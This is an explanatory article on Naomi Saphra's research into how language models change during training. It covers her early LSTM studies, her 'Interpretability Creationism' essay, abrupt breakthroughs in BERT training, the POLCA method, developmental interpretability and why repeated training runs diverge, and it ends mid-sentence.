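# Naomi Saphra on how language models change during training and what interpretability can show

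## Saphra's work and the case for studying training

Naomi Saphra is a computer scientist who studies training dynamics, or how a language model's weights, internal structure and behaviour change during training. She finished a PhD on the subject at the University of Edinburgh in 2021, advised by Adam Lopez, and then worked as a postdoctoral researcher with Kyunghyun Cho at New York University until 2023. That year she joined Harvard's Kempner Institute in its first cohort of research fellows, and on 1 July 2026 she moved to Boston University as an assistant professor, according to John (2026), in *Kempner Institute Celebrates Research Fellows Naomi Saphra and Alex Damian*. Throughout her work, she argues that nobody can properly explain a trained model without knowing how training produced it.

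### How training works

A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. Between input and output lie layers of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, the weights, start out random. A training program shows the model some text, looks up the probability it gave to each word that actually followed, and computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted. For a text of $T$ words the usual loss is

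$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

so a word to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and a word at 0.01 adds about 4.6. The program then works out the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a tiny change in each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is stochastic gradient descent ("stochastic" because each step uses a random sample of the text). After enough steps the model writes fluent sentences, though nobody has put a rule of grammar into it.

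Chance also affects the result of training. Two runs end with different weights even if they differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. In an abstract for a talk at UC Davis' *Linguistics/Statistics Seminar*, Saphra describes training as a recipe of "time, data, and luck". To study the role of time, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at particular moments. They also want to know how well a model generalizes, meaning how well it handles inputs that were not in its training data. Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour, often from its internal structure, and most of their work covers only the last checkpoint.

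Saphra's interest in the earlier stages of training goes back to an undergraduate project. In a 2025 interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she recalled training networks on informal social media text, which was too varied for them to learn well. The natural remedy was to start with more orderly text, such as the Wall Street Journal, and switch later. At scale, the easy start turned out to be "poison" because the model settled on simple solutions and then memorized the exceptions. Another interview, EleutherAI's *Naomi Saphra*, traces her path from there through curriculum learning (choosing what a model should see first) to training dynamics.

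### The early studies with Lopez

Her PhD work used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a sentence from left to right and update an internal state with each word. Transformers, the architecture behind current chatbots, have since replaced LSTMs, so the results are now mostly of historical interest, though they supply part of the evidence for her later argument.

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Language Models Learn POS First*, trained a two-layer LSTM on 1.6 gigabytes of English Wikipedia and tracked when two kinds of information appeared in it. These were part of speech (POS), which depends mostly on nearby words, and topic, which they represented by the article a passage came from. Information about part of speech appeared almost immediately, peaked early, then declined slightly and levelled off, while information about topic kept increasing throughout training. They also measured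 how concentrated the gradient was for each word, using the ratio $\|x\|_2/\|x\|_1$, which is high when most of a vector's magnitude is in a few units. Gradients for frequent words in closed classes, such as pronouns and prepositions, were concentrated from the start and soon stabilized, while those for nouns and verbs kept growing more concentrated. Saphra and Lopez took this as a second sign that the model learns syntax before content. It is a weaker sign, because the ratio measures how concentrated an update is but doesn't show what the affected units do.

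The usual tool for such questions was a probe, a small model used to predict a property from a network's internal states. In the fuller version of the work, *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (2018), Saphra and Lopez found that probe results hardly changed over a training run in which the language model changed a great deal. So they used SVCCA, which Maithra Raghu and colleagues had introduced in *SVCCA* (2017). The method runs two networks on the same text and reduces each one's internal states to the directions that carry 99% of their variation. It then pairs directions from the two networks so that their values rise and fall together as closely as possible, and averages the correlations.

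After each of 50 passes through the training data, Saphra and Lopez compared the language model with separate LSTMs trained to predict a tag for the next word. A high similarity score suggests that the language model has arranged its states much as a network built for that tag would. Two language models with different initial weights scored only about 0.64 against each other, which set a practical ceiling, and taggers trained on shuffled labels set a floor. Coarse part of speech scored highest in the recurrent layers. Topic scored lowest, took longest to settle, and even fell below its own shuffled-label floor. They suggested this happened because the model had at first discarded the wider context that topic depends on.

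The ordering depends partly on which word the taggers label. When they labelled the word just read instead of the next word, coarse part of speech lost its consistent lead. There were also two possible explanations for why local information would come first. Short patterns might help the model learn longer ones, or they might be so easy and frequent that they dominate the gradient and hinder learning of the longer ones.

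Saphra and Lopez took up the scaffolding idea in two 2020 papers, *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* and *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*, the second of which extended the first. Their running example is "either", which predicts a later "or" regardless of the words in between. They generated a corpus of a million random symbols from a vocabulary of a thousand and inserted 1,000 instances of a rule, in which an opening symbol is followed by a span of other symbols and then a closing symbol. In one version, the spans came from a set of 100 phrases that each also appeared 1,000 times elsewhere in the corpus, so the model could learn them as units. In the other version, the spans appeared only within the rule.

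Familiar spans made the rule quicker to learn as long as the test used the same spans. When the test used random ones, models from the familiar version never learned to predict the closing symbol. This looks like plain failure to learn the rule, but it wasn't quite that. Saphra and Lopez estimated the opening symbol's separate contribution to the prediction and found that these models had connected it to the closing symbol, and had done so earlier than the others. They had also tangled it up with the phrase in between. The measure of tangling compares the joint contribution of two sets of words, $A$ and $B$, with the sum of their separate contributions to the internal state $h$:

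$$DI(A,B)=\frac{\lVert h_{A\cup B}-(h_A+h_B)\rVert}{\lVert h_{A\cup B}\rVert}$$

The value is zero when the meanings add up, roughly as in "slice of cake", and should be higher for an idiom like "piece of cake". The value between the opening symbol and the span was higher in the models with familiar spans, and it grew during training. On real English text, the value was lower for words further apart in the sentence's grammatical structure, even among pairs the same number of words apart.

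Speed alone would not have supported the scaffolding account, because an unpredictable span also produces large errors that drown out the signal from the rule, so the argument relies on interdependence. The artificial phrases were also predictable only by rote, which makes them a poor stand-in for English. Saphra (2021) acknowledges in her thesis, *Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models*, that she has no causal evidence that scaffolding explains why models learn part of speech before topic. Getting that evidence would require interfering with the scaffolding and seeing whether the order changed.

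### The argument of *Interpretability Creationism*

*Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, makes the general case for studying training and develops an idea from a short section of Saphra's thesis, "The Perils of Creationism". Both open with the cuckoo. For centuries, Saphra writes, Europeans thought a cuckoo's egg honoured the bird whose nest it was laid in, because it let the host show Christian hospitality, and the host did feed the intruder more eagerly than her own evicted chicks. Someone who only watches the feeding can't tell whether it is hospitality or parasitism, but the evolution of the cuckoo's role shows that it is parasitism.

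She thinks interpretability researchers are often like those birdwatchers. They open a finished model and find a neuron that responds to one kind of input, or an attention pattern (which words the model uses when it processes another word) that follows the sentence's syntax. The pattern matches something linguists already believe in, so the researchers infer a purpose for it and treat that purpose as the explanation. Saphra compares this to the just-so story of how the leopard got his spots. Switching off parts of the finished model helps somewhat, but it can put the network in conditions that never occurred in training, where odd behaviour proves little.

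Evolutionary biology offers four other readings of such a pattern. The essay gives the biological cases, and each implies something different about what a researcher should find across checkpoints:

- The feature may be vestigial, like the human tailbone: it mattered early in training but no longer serves the trained model. Removing it should damage an early checkpoint and leave a late one unharmed.
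- It may depend on another feature, as a complex eye depends on earlier light sensing. Then it should not appear until the other one has.
- It may compete with another feature, as a keen sense of smell can come at the expense of sight. Holding one back should then help the other.
- It may be a side effect that never did anything, like junk DNA, and removing it should make no difference at any stage.

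In the last checkpoint a vestige and a side effect look the same, which is the best short argument for looking at the others.

Saphra expects vestiges because early models behave so differently from late ones. Language models at first resemble n-gram models, which predict from counts of short word sequences, and only later show linguistic patterns. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) supports this, finding that the predictions of every model it examined came to follow n-gram probabilities for longer and longer sequences during training. But a distinct early phase need not leave anything behind, so vestiges still have to be shown case by case.

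Her favourite case comes from image classifiers, where some neurons fire strongly for a single class, such as cats, and look essential. But she told Quanta Magazine that networks perform better when an intervention during training stops these neurons from developing. According to a set of notes on her March 2026 podcast appearance, *The Information Bottleneck* (2026), selective neurons are also important early on as scaffolding. The two claims are hard to reconcile. If a network performs better when selective neurons never develop, they were apparently unnecessary early on too, and "competing feature" would describe them at least as well as "vestigial". Showing that they are vestigial would require suppressing them at different stages of training and finding that this does harm early but not late.

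The essay also gives an example from language. Words that are close in a sentence's syntax tree tend to have similar internal representations, and researchers have taken this to mean that the model processes sentences hierarchically. The similarity could equally come from how often words occur together, since "football" and "match" appear together far more often than "uncle" and "football". Saphra argues that evidence from training supports the hierarchical interpretation, because models pick up local information first and learn long dependencies more easily when they can build on short familiar phrases. Her argument is reasonable, but it rests partly on LSTM experiments in which familiar phrases produced a rule that failed on unfamiliar ones, so the training history makes hierarchy more plausible without ruling out the word-frequency explanation. In her other example, clusters of fine-tuned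 models behave differently on new data, and researchers needed checkpoints to show that the clusters were not just earlier and later stages of one training path.

Saphra proposes that researchers take whatever analysis they run on the final model, repeat it on several intermediate checkpoints, and see whether the conclusion still makes sense. She says this adds "very little" overhead, which seems right for models with public checkpoints, such as MultiBERTs and Pythia. It is often impossible for commercial models. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that even companies that allow some access to a model's internals rarely share checkpoints from training.

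In The Gradient, she concedes that causal claims, including those drawn from training dynamics, need interventions, just as research on antibiotic resistance has to expose bacteria to antibiotics on purpose. She also accepts that a finished model is enough to support some claims, such as that a neuron activates in the presence of some property or that some information remains accessible. But she hints that even claims like these can be wrong when she lists, among the obvious facts of ancient anatomy, that eyes see, hearts pump blood "and brains are refrigerators".

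These concessions leave a narrower thesis than her later slogans suggest. The Information Bottleneck podcast's summary of its episode *Training Is Nothing Like Learning with Naomi Saphra (Harvard)* (2026) describes her explaining why "you can't do interpretability without understanding training dynamics". Taken literally, this is too strong. A finished network's weights determine the probabilities it gives on any input, so two networks with identical weights would behave identically even if they were trained differently. Training history matters because people can't simply read an explanation off billions of weights, and because some questions involve more than one set of weights, such as whether a retrained model would do the same thing. Saphra is more careful in the Quanta interview, where she says that most researchers ask how a model works, while she asks why it works that way. She thinks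 the second question matters for predicting what the model will do in future.

### How far the evolutionary analogy goes

Saphra likes to adapt a line by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." But she grants in The Gradient that gradient descent is "not literally biological evolution", so some inferences about evolution may not apply to training.

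Evolution and gradient descent are both path dependent. They modify what is already there and cannot redesign it from scratch, so early accidents can constrain everything that follows. Saphra's thesis describes an experiment in which Achille and colleagues trained image networks on blurred pictures first and sharp ones later. The networks never recovered, much as kittens raised with restricted vision never acquire normal sight.

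The biological idea of a vestige applies partly to language models. A harmless structure that has no effect on the loss produces no gradient, so training won't remove it unless the designers have added a separate pressure to shrink weights. A harmful structure does produce a gradient, and training should wear it away. It could survive if other parts of the network had come to rely on it, or if the harm appeared only on new data, which the training loss doesn't measure. Saphra's suggestion that a vestigial property might be "holding the model back" therefore needs more explanation than the survival of a harmless one.

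Natural selection itself does not carry over to a training run, which has no population, reproduction or inheritance. Selection sorts random variations among many organisms, whereas gradient descent calculates an improvement to one network and applies it. Something like selection does happen among the architectures and training methods that researchers keep or abandon, a point the thesis makes by quoting Wang. A single run is arguably closer to the growth of one organism. Trott makes this comparison in *How a model got its weights*, where he defends the study of training by pointing to developmental psychology and the milestones of infant language.

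Saphra's thesis avoids analogies between children and networks because it makes no claims about cognition. It also stresses that, unlike with a child, a researcher can see every weight and gradient in a model as it learns and can interfere with the learning directly. Saphra and her collaborators later did this with masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words, by suppressing a syntactic attention pattern during training. Nobody can do the equivalent in biology, such as rerunning the evolution of the cuckoo with one trait suppressed.

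## Abrupt changes within a training run

The experiment with the suppressed attention pattern is the main one in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), by Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues. The paper is Saphra's most detailed study of breakthroughs, which are sudden changes in a model's behaviour or structure within a short stretch of training. The team trained BERT-base, a 12-layer masked language model, on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, hiding 15% of the words. They used three random seeds and analysed the first 300,000 steps.

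### Syntactic attention structure

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, each with its own attention pattern. In "The bird builds ugly nests", "nests" is the object of "builds", and "ugly" modifies "nests". A model can use both links to fill in "nests". In a trained BERT, one head may put most of its weight on links between adjectives and nouns, while another specializes in verbs and their objects. Chen and colleagues call this specialization syntactic attention structure.

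To measure it, they use attention as a crude parser. For each word, they take the other word with the strongest attention link to it, in either direction, as a head's prediction of the word it depends on. They pick the most accurate head for each type of grammatical relation, and the unlabeled attachment score is the share of correct predictions over all relations. In the example, if the heads correctly attach "ugly" to "nests" and "nests" to "builds" but wrongly attach "bird" to "nests", the score over those three words is two out of three, or 0.67.

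A model's attention could follow syntactic structure while the model still gets grammar wrong, so Chen and colleagues tested grammatical ability separately. They used BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence ending in "himself". The researchers hide each word of a sentence in turn and add up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the hidden words. The model passes a pair if the acceptable sentence gets the higher total, so guessing gives a score of 0.5.

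They date a breakthrough by looking for the point where a curve $f$ bends upwards most sharply:

$$\operatorname{break}(f,\Delta)=\arg\max_t\;[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]$$

Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.52, 0.53, 0.54, 0.66 and 0.70 at 10,000, 15,000, 20,000, 25,000 and 30,000 steps, and $\Delta$ is 5,000. At 15,000 steps, the next gain minus the previous one is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. At 20,000 it is 0.12 − 0.01 = 0.11, and at 25,000 it is 0.04 − 0.12 = −0.08. The break is therefore at 20,000 steps, where the steep rise begins. The formula can locate a breakthrough but can't show that one occurred, because it gives an answer for almost any curve, however gentle. On a falling curve, such as loss, it finds the end of a drop unless one reverses the sign.

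### The order of events

In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attachment score rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and BLiMP accuracy then rose abruptly. The team also fine-tuned each checkpoint on GLUE, a set of general language-understanding tasks, and GLUE scores jumped when the attention structure appeared.

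Chen and colleagues also tracked the complexity of the model's internal representations, mainly through their intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions they occupy. Complexity fell for most of training, especially steeply just before the attention structure appeared, but it rose between the attention break and the grammar break. The team interprets the rise as a short memorization phase, in which the model quickly takes in information after finding a simple structure.

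The jumps remained when the team replaced pass-or-fail scores with continuous ones, which is relevant to the dispute over whether emergence is a measurement artefact. They also remained when the team measured training progress by how far the weights had moved instead of by the number of steps.

None of this shows that the attention structure produces the grammar. There was also reason to doubt that it does, because across the 25 MultiBERTs (copies of BERT trained with different seeds), the attachment score did not correlate significantly with BLiMP accuracy or loss.

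### Promoting and suppressing the structure

So the team intervened during training by adding a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{x_j\in D(x_i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss for filling in words, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention any head places on a pair of words. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure by penalizing attention between grammatical neighbours, while a negative $\lambda$ rewards that attention. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds, with standard errors, were as follows.

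| Training | Loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.02 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 ± 0.03 | 0.59 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 ± 0.01 | 0.69 ± 0.02 | 0.67 ± 0.03 |
| Structure suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.00 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |

The suppressed model was worse overall, but its loss began to drop much earlier, at about 6,000 steps, and for a while it did better than the normal model. Chen and colleagues infer that it had learned a competing strategy that the attention structure normally holds back. The suppressed model got better at filling in words when it could see a long stretch of text around them before it improved with shorter stretches. It also put less attention on the nearest words. They conclude that it was relying on the general content of a passage,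 a bit like a model that ignores word order. This is the least settled part of the paper, which gives contradictory accounts of whether the suppressed model's attention is more or less spread out than normal.

The team interprets the episode as simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns first, sometimes at the expense of better ones. If syntactic attention is an easy pattern that crowds out something useful, suppressing it briefly should help. Suppressing it for 3,000 steps did help slightly, and the attention structure then appeared sooner and more strongly than in a normal run. With longer suppression, the spike in attention structure shrank and eventually vanished.

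Models did worst on every measure when the team lifted the penalty during the transition at around 6,000 steps. Lifting it afterwards also kept the attention structure from forming, but did less damage. Chen and colleagues suggest that a breakthrough is a critical point, when a bad step by the optimizer can do lasting harm. One plausible explanation is that the model has by then moved too far toward an alternative strategy to recover syntactic attention, and lifting the penalty removes the pressure to finish learning that alternative. This is a conjecture, but it fits their finding that no model went through the alternative transition and then the syntactic one.

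### Is the structure necessary for grammar?

The abstract states that syntactic attention is "necessary for the development of grammatical capabilities", which is stronger than the results support. Guessing scores 0.5 on BLiMP, so a suppressed model at 0.67 keeps about 70% of the normal model's lead over chance. Promoting the structure didn't improve grammar either. The promoted model only matched the normal one at 100,000 steps, and at 300,000 it scored 0.77 against 0.75, which is well within the normal model's standard error of 0.05. The penalty is also imprecise, because grammatical neighbours are often adjacent words that are useful to each other for other reasons. Chen and colleagues accept that the penalty may be acting on something closely associated with the structure.

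There is still decent evidence for the weaker claim that the structure, or something close to it, helps. The suppressed model's grammar didn't catch up with longer training. Its grammar score was 0.62 at 300,000 steps, even though its GLUE average had nearly reached the normal level. When brief suppression shifted the point in training at which the attention structure appeared, the abrupt change in grammar performance still came after it.

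The conclusion about simplicity bias should also be narrower. Briefly suppressing the simple pattern gave a loss advantage of 0.02 at 100,000 steps, but this had disappeared by 300,000, when both models had a loss of 1.55. In this experiment, learning the simple pattern early slowed training somewhat but had no measurable effect on eventual quality.

### Why a smooth curve can hide jumps

BERT's visible drop is unusual, since most loss curves are smooth for most of training. But a smooth curve can include many breakthroughs. If a model learns 1,000 skills at different times, and each lowers the average loss by 0.002 within a few hundred steps, the loss falls by 2 in total without a visible step in the curve.

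There is now good evidence for something like this in much larger models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the loss on individual tokens (words or pieces of words) in models of up to 6 billion parameters. A typical token's loss stayed flat, dropped over a limited interval and went flat again. They approximated the speed at which the total loss falls at time $a$ as

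$$L'(a)\approx\int p(\tau)\,g(a-\tau)\,d\tau$$

where $p(\tau)$ describes how many tokens the model learns around time $\tau$ and $g$ is the typical shape of one drop. This closely reproduced the measured curve, so the smoothness comes mainly from the spread of learning times. They did fit each token with a single S-shaped step, which works poorly for a token that depends on several skills.

*In-Context Algebra* (2025) found that models trained on algebra problems with different random seeds all went through the same abrupt early stages, such as learning to copy facts from the prompt, but acquired later skills more gradually.

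### POLCA

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) splits up each token's loss to handle tokens that need several skills. Its method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), treats training as a path through a space with one dimension per weight.

At regular checkpoints, it first finds the direction in that space along which the loss curves most sharply, excluding directions it has already chosen. (These are the top eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.) It then discards directions along which the average loss rises over the whole run, because the weights tend to swing back and forth along these without lasting progress.

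Next it divides each example's change in loss among the remaining directions. For example $x$, direction $b$ and weights $\theta_t$ at checkpoint $t$, the share is approximately

$$\langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

which is the slope of the example's loss along $b$ multiplied by the distance the weights moved along $b$. If the slope is −0.3 and the weights move by 0.2, this direction accounts for a fall of 0.06. POLCA adds a correction for curvature, which turns out to be small. The running total of these shares gives every example one curve per direction. A clustering algorithm then groups examples with similar curves, separately for each direction, so an example can belong to several groups.

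The main test was a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Each digit of the answer has a position (units, tens and so on), and some digits also require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. When Kangaslahti and colleagues clustered ordinary loss curves, the clusters largely reflected digit position but not carrying. Only 51% of the digits in the best cluster for carrying involved a carry, compared with 97% in POLCA's best cluster. After step 1,000, when the overall loss had flattened out, 36% of POLCA's clusters still showed a breakthrough, compared with none of the clusters based on ordinary loss curves.

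This comparison somewhat overstates POLCA's advantage. Its 97% is the best result among clusters along up to 50 directions, while the ordinary loss was clustered only once, and the team tuned the clustering settings on this same task. The best cluster from random directions reached 90%, so much of the gain on carrying seems to come from splitting the loss along any set of directions. The choice of directions matters more for finding late breakthroughs, which appeared in only 3% of clusters with random directions.

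For English, the team trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and used parts of speech to label the clusters. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. One cluster contained places where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Along another direction, noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved the opposite way from similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. These clusters are suggestive, but the team refined the labels by hand, and English has no known correct labels to check them against, as there were for carrying.

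It is also unclear how much a jump along one direction shows about ability. The weights move along $b$ by the same amount for every example, so a sudden movement produces simultaneous jumps in all the examples sensitive to it. Changes along other directions can cancel those jumps, and the ordinary loss on the same examples often stays smooth. POLCA may therefore find when the model acquires one ingredient of a skill, rather than when it can suddenly do something new.

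Kangaslahti and colleagues list further limits. Finding Hessian directions takes a lot of compute, and large models may not have checkpoints saved often enough. A single direction may also mix several concepts, and labels based on parts of speech don't capture anything outside grammar.

### Using training dynamics to train better

Saphra has also worked on changing the course of training to make it more efficient. *Dynamic Masking Rate Schedules for MLM Pretraining* (2023) lowered the share of hidden words from 30% to 15% during training. BERT-base trained this way was 1.89 times as fast to reach the best GLUE score of a model with a fixed 15% rate. Raising the share instead didn't help. In *Fast Forwarding Low-Rank Training*, Rahamim, Saphra and colleagues (2024) repeated the latest weight update while it kept lowering the loss on 32 held-out examples. This saved 41–87% of the computation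 in low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to fixed weights, but the method failed in ordinary full training.

### Comparison with developmental interpretability

The approach most similar to Saphra's is developmental interpretability, a programme associated with Timaeus, an AI safety nonprofit founded by Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the wider field, cites her creationism essay when describing the programme. Both study how structure forms during training, but they measure different things.

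Timaeus mainly uses the local learning coefficient, written $\lambda$ (no relation to the penalty strength above). It describes how quickly the volume $V$ of nearby weight settings shrinks as one demands a loss closer to the minimum. Leaving out a logarithmic factor,

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the extra loss one allows. Take a model with two weights. If the loss rises as $u^2+v^2$, the low-loss region is a disc, and making $\epsilon$ 100 times smaller makes its area 100 times smaller, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss rises as $(u+v)^2$, changes in the two weights can cancel. The region is then a strip whose area shrinks only tenfold, and $\lambda=1/2$. A low coefficient means that the weights can vary in many ways without affecting the loss, which makes the solution simpler in this sense.

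Timaeus draws on singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. For a Bayesian learner with $n$ training examples, the theory ranks regions of weight space by a free energy of roughly $nL+\lambda\log n$, where $L$ is the loss and $\lambda$ is a coefficient that measures complexity. The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose an accurate solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but a coefficient 10 higher. The learner favours the simple solution until $0.01n$ exceeds $10\log n$, at about 9,100 examples, and then switches abruptly to the accurate one. This gives Timaeus a reason to expect breakthroughs. The weak point in this reasoning is that gradient descent isn't Bayesian learning, and Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that the general connection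 is still unexplained. Saphra's work has no single theory of this kind and draws on simplicity bias, critical learning periods and evolutionary analogy.

They estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a 3-million-parameter language model and used its plateaus to divide the run into five stages. The model first learned which word tends to follow which, then common longer phrases. Over the next two stages it formed an induction circuit, which lets a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. They found no notable change in the fifth stage. With this method, researchers don't have to know in advance what to look for, whereas Chen and colleagues had to start with a structure that linguists could name. But the coefficient is one number for the whole model, so researchers still have to find out what changed.

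Like the learning coefficient, POLCA works without a named structure. It follows directions in which the loss curves sharply, while the learning coefficient is sensitive to directions in which the loss barely changes. A newer Timaeus measure is closer to POLCA in purpose. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) measured how the loss on each token varies with small changes to each attention head, and used the results to map tokens. The map showed the induction circuit forming and revealed a previously unnoticed structure for counting spaces. The map looked much the same across four seeds.

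The two programmes agree on much. Hoogland and colleagues liken their results to the rise in complexity that Chen and colleagues found, and Kangaslahti and colleagues cite singular learning theory as one reason to expect hidden breakthroughs. Murfet also doesn't expect the loss curves of large models to show hundreds of clear steps. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, he said that researchers would need other ways to find structure in a process that looks uniform from outside.

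The best test so far of whether this geometry reflects particular mechanisms had mixed results. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied bracket matching in Pythia-1B at 154 checkpoints. When a component's importance to the task changed, the curvature around its weights tended to change too (median correlation 0.51), but much of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model.

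According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, nobody has yet used the learning coefficient to predict a transition before it happened. The break formula can't do this either, since it needs a checkpoint from after the break. Chen and colleagues have stronger causal evidence, though only for the one structure they studied, because they changed it during training and observed the effects. Hoogland and colleagues leave the causal link between the geometry and the model's development to future work.

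## Why repeated training runs end differently

Two runs with the same data and settings can reach almost the same test score and still learn different rules. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found an early case in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. Saphra, a co-author, later used it in her creationism essay as the example of clustered models. Earlier comparisons of training runs had mostly used image classifiers, and runs that started from the same pretrained model usually ended in one connected region of low loss. The 2022 paper tested whether this was also true of models trained on text.

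### Linear connectivity

They compared copies of BERT-base fine-tuned on the same task with different random seeds. The main task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" doesn't. A model that only checks for shared words would accept both. This shortcut causes few errors on ordinary test data, so the team also used HANS, an out-of-distribution dataset designed to detect it.

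To compare two models with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, they blended the weights,

$$\theta_\alpha=\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B$$

moving $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and measured the loss of each blend on ordinary data. The height of the loss barrier between the models is

$$\max_\alpha\,[L(\theta_\alpha)-\alpha L(\theta_A)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)]$$

If both models have a loss of 0.4 and the worst blend has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is 0.5. Two models with no barrier between them lie in the same basin of the loss. For clustering, the team used the highest barrier on any part of the line between two models, which also detects bumps that the formula above can miss.

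The 100 inference models formed two clusters, with low barriers inside each cluster and higher ones between them. The smaller cluster, of 12 models, largely ignored word order, while the larger one was sensitive to syntax. Their average accuracies on ordinary data were nearly equal, at 83.9% and 84.4%. On HANS pairs that share the same words but whose second sentence doesn't follow from the first, the smaller cluster averaged 9.6% and the larger one 30.1%. Even the larger cluster therefore treated shared words as evidence that the second sentence follows in most of these pairs. It also had its own shortcut of accepting any sentence that forms a complete grammatical part of the first one.

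Slow learning can explain some of the models in the worse cluster, but not all of them. The team checked this on a second task, recognizing paraphrased questions, where the models also formed two clusters. They measured the barriers at three stages of fine-tuning. Models near the boundary drifted toward the better cluster, so they may just have needed more training. Those deep inside the worse cluster moved closer to its centre, which showed that they were trapped.

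The pattern is not universal. On the paraphrase task, the clusters differed only slightly on out-of-distribution data, and performance on ordinary data tracked the barriers more closely. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one model out of 48 was separated from the rest, and it handled new kinds of sentences better than any of the others. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer, showed no clear clusters. Longer pretraining may remove the split, although RoBERTa's training also differed in other ways.

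### Mapping the routes

Linear connectivity mainly compares where runs end, while *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) maps how they get there. At each checkpoint, the researchers computed 14 statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and spread. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a process moves between a few unobserved states, that each state produces typical measurements, and that the next state depends only on the current one. The states and the moves between them make up the map of training.

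Hu and colleagues trained models on a small arithmetic task with 40 seeds. Some runs went straight from the first state to the one where they solved the problem, while others passed through "detour" states and took thousands of epochs (passes through the data) longer. The time a run spent in each state accounted for 98% of the variation in how long it took to learn, but the researchers calculated this from finished runs, so it isn't a forecast. Adding a normalization layer and using smaller batches removed the detours and made learning about 30 times faster. Detours also appeared in an image classifier when the researchers removed stabilizing components from it. How much the seed matters depends on the training setup as well as the task.

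They also mapped five MultiBERTs runs. Two took one route and three took another, though the loss fell at about the same rate in all five. It is unclear whether the route affects what the finished models do.

### How data composition selects a rule

In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis looked for the source of such differences in the training data. They trained small transformers from scratch on artificial English with a vocabulary of 72. In one task, the model turns a statement into a question. Two rules give the right question for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. All the training questions fit both rules.

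The out-of-distribution test uses sentences like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The linear rule turns this into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", and the hierarchical rule turns it into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model scores 0% if it always applies the linear rule and 100% if it always applies the hierarchical rule. A second task changes verbs from past to present tense. For "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the hierarchical rule gives "smiles", which agrees with "zebra", while the linear rule gives "smile", which agrees with the nearest noun, "peacocks".

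The clause "who doesn't sing" is center-embedded, meaning it interrupts the clause around it. The team couldn't include sentences with such clauses in the training questions without giving away the correct rule, so they put them in a side task where the model only had to copy statements. Without center-embedded sentences, none of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule, even when the model copied other kinds of statement. When all the copied statements were center-embedded, most seeds learned it, so the models had learned to form questions partly from statements.

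Qin and colleagues think this happens because center-embedding makes local prediction inefficient. A model can predict a verb from the previous word or two if the verb always comes right after its subject, but when a clause of varying length can come between them, keeping track of which verb belongs to which subject works better.

When the copied statements were a mixture of center-embedded and simpler ones, many runs switched back and forth between the rules. The team measured this instability by saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and averaging the change in out-of-distribution accuracy from one to the next:

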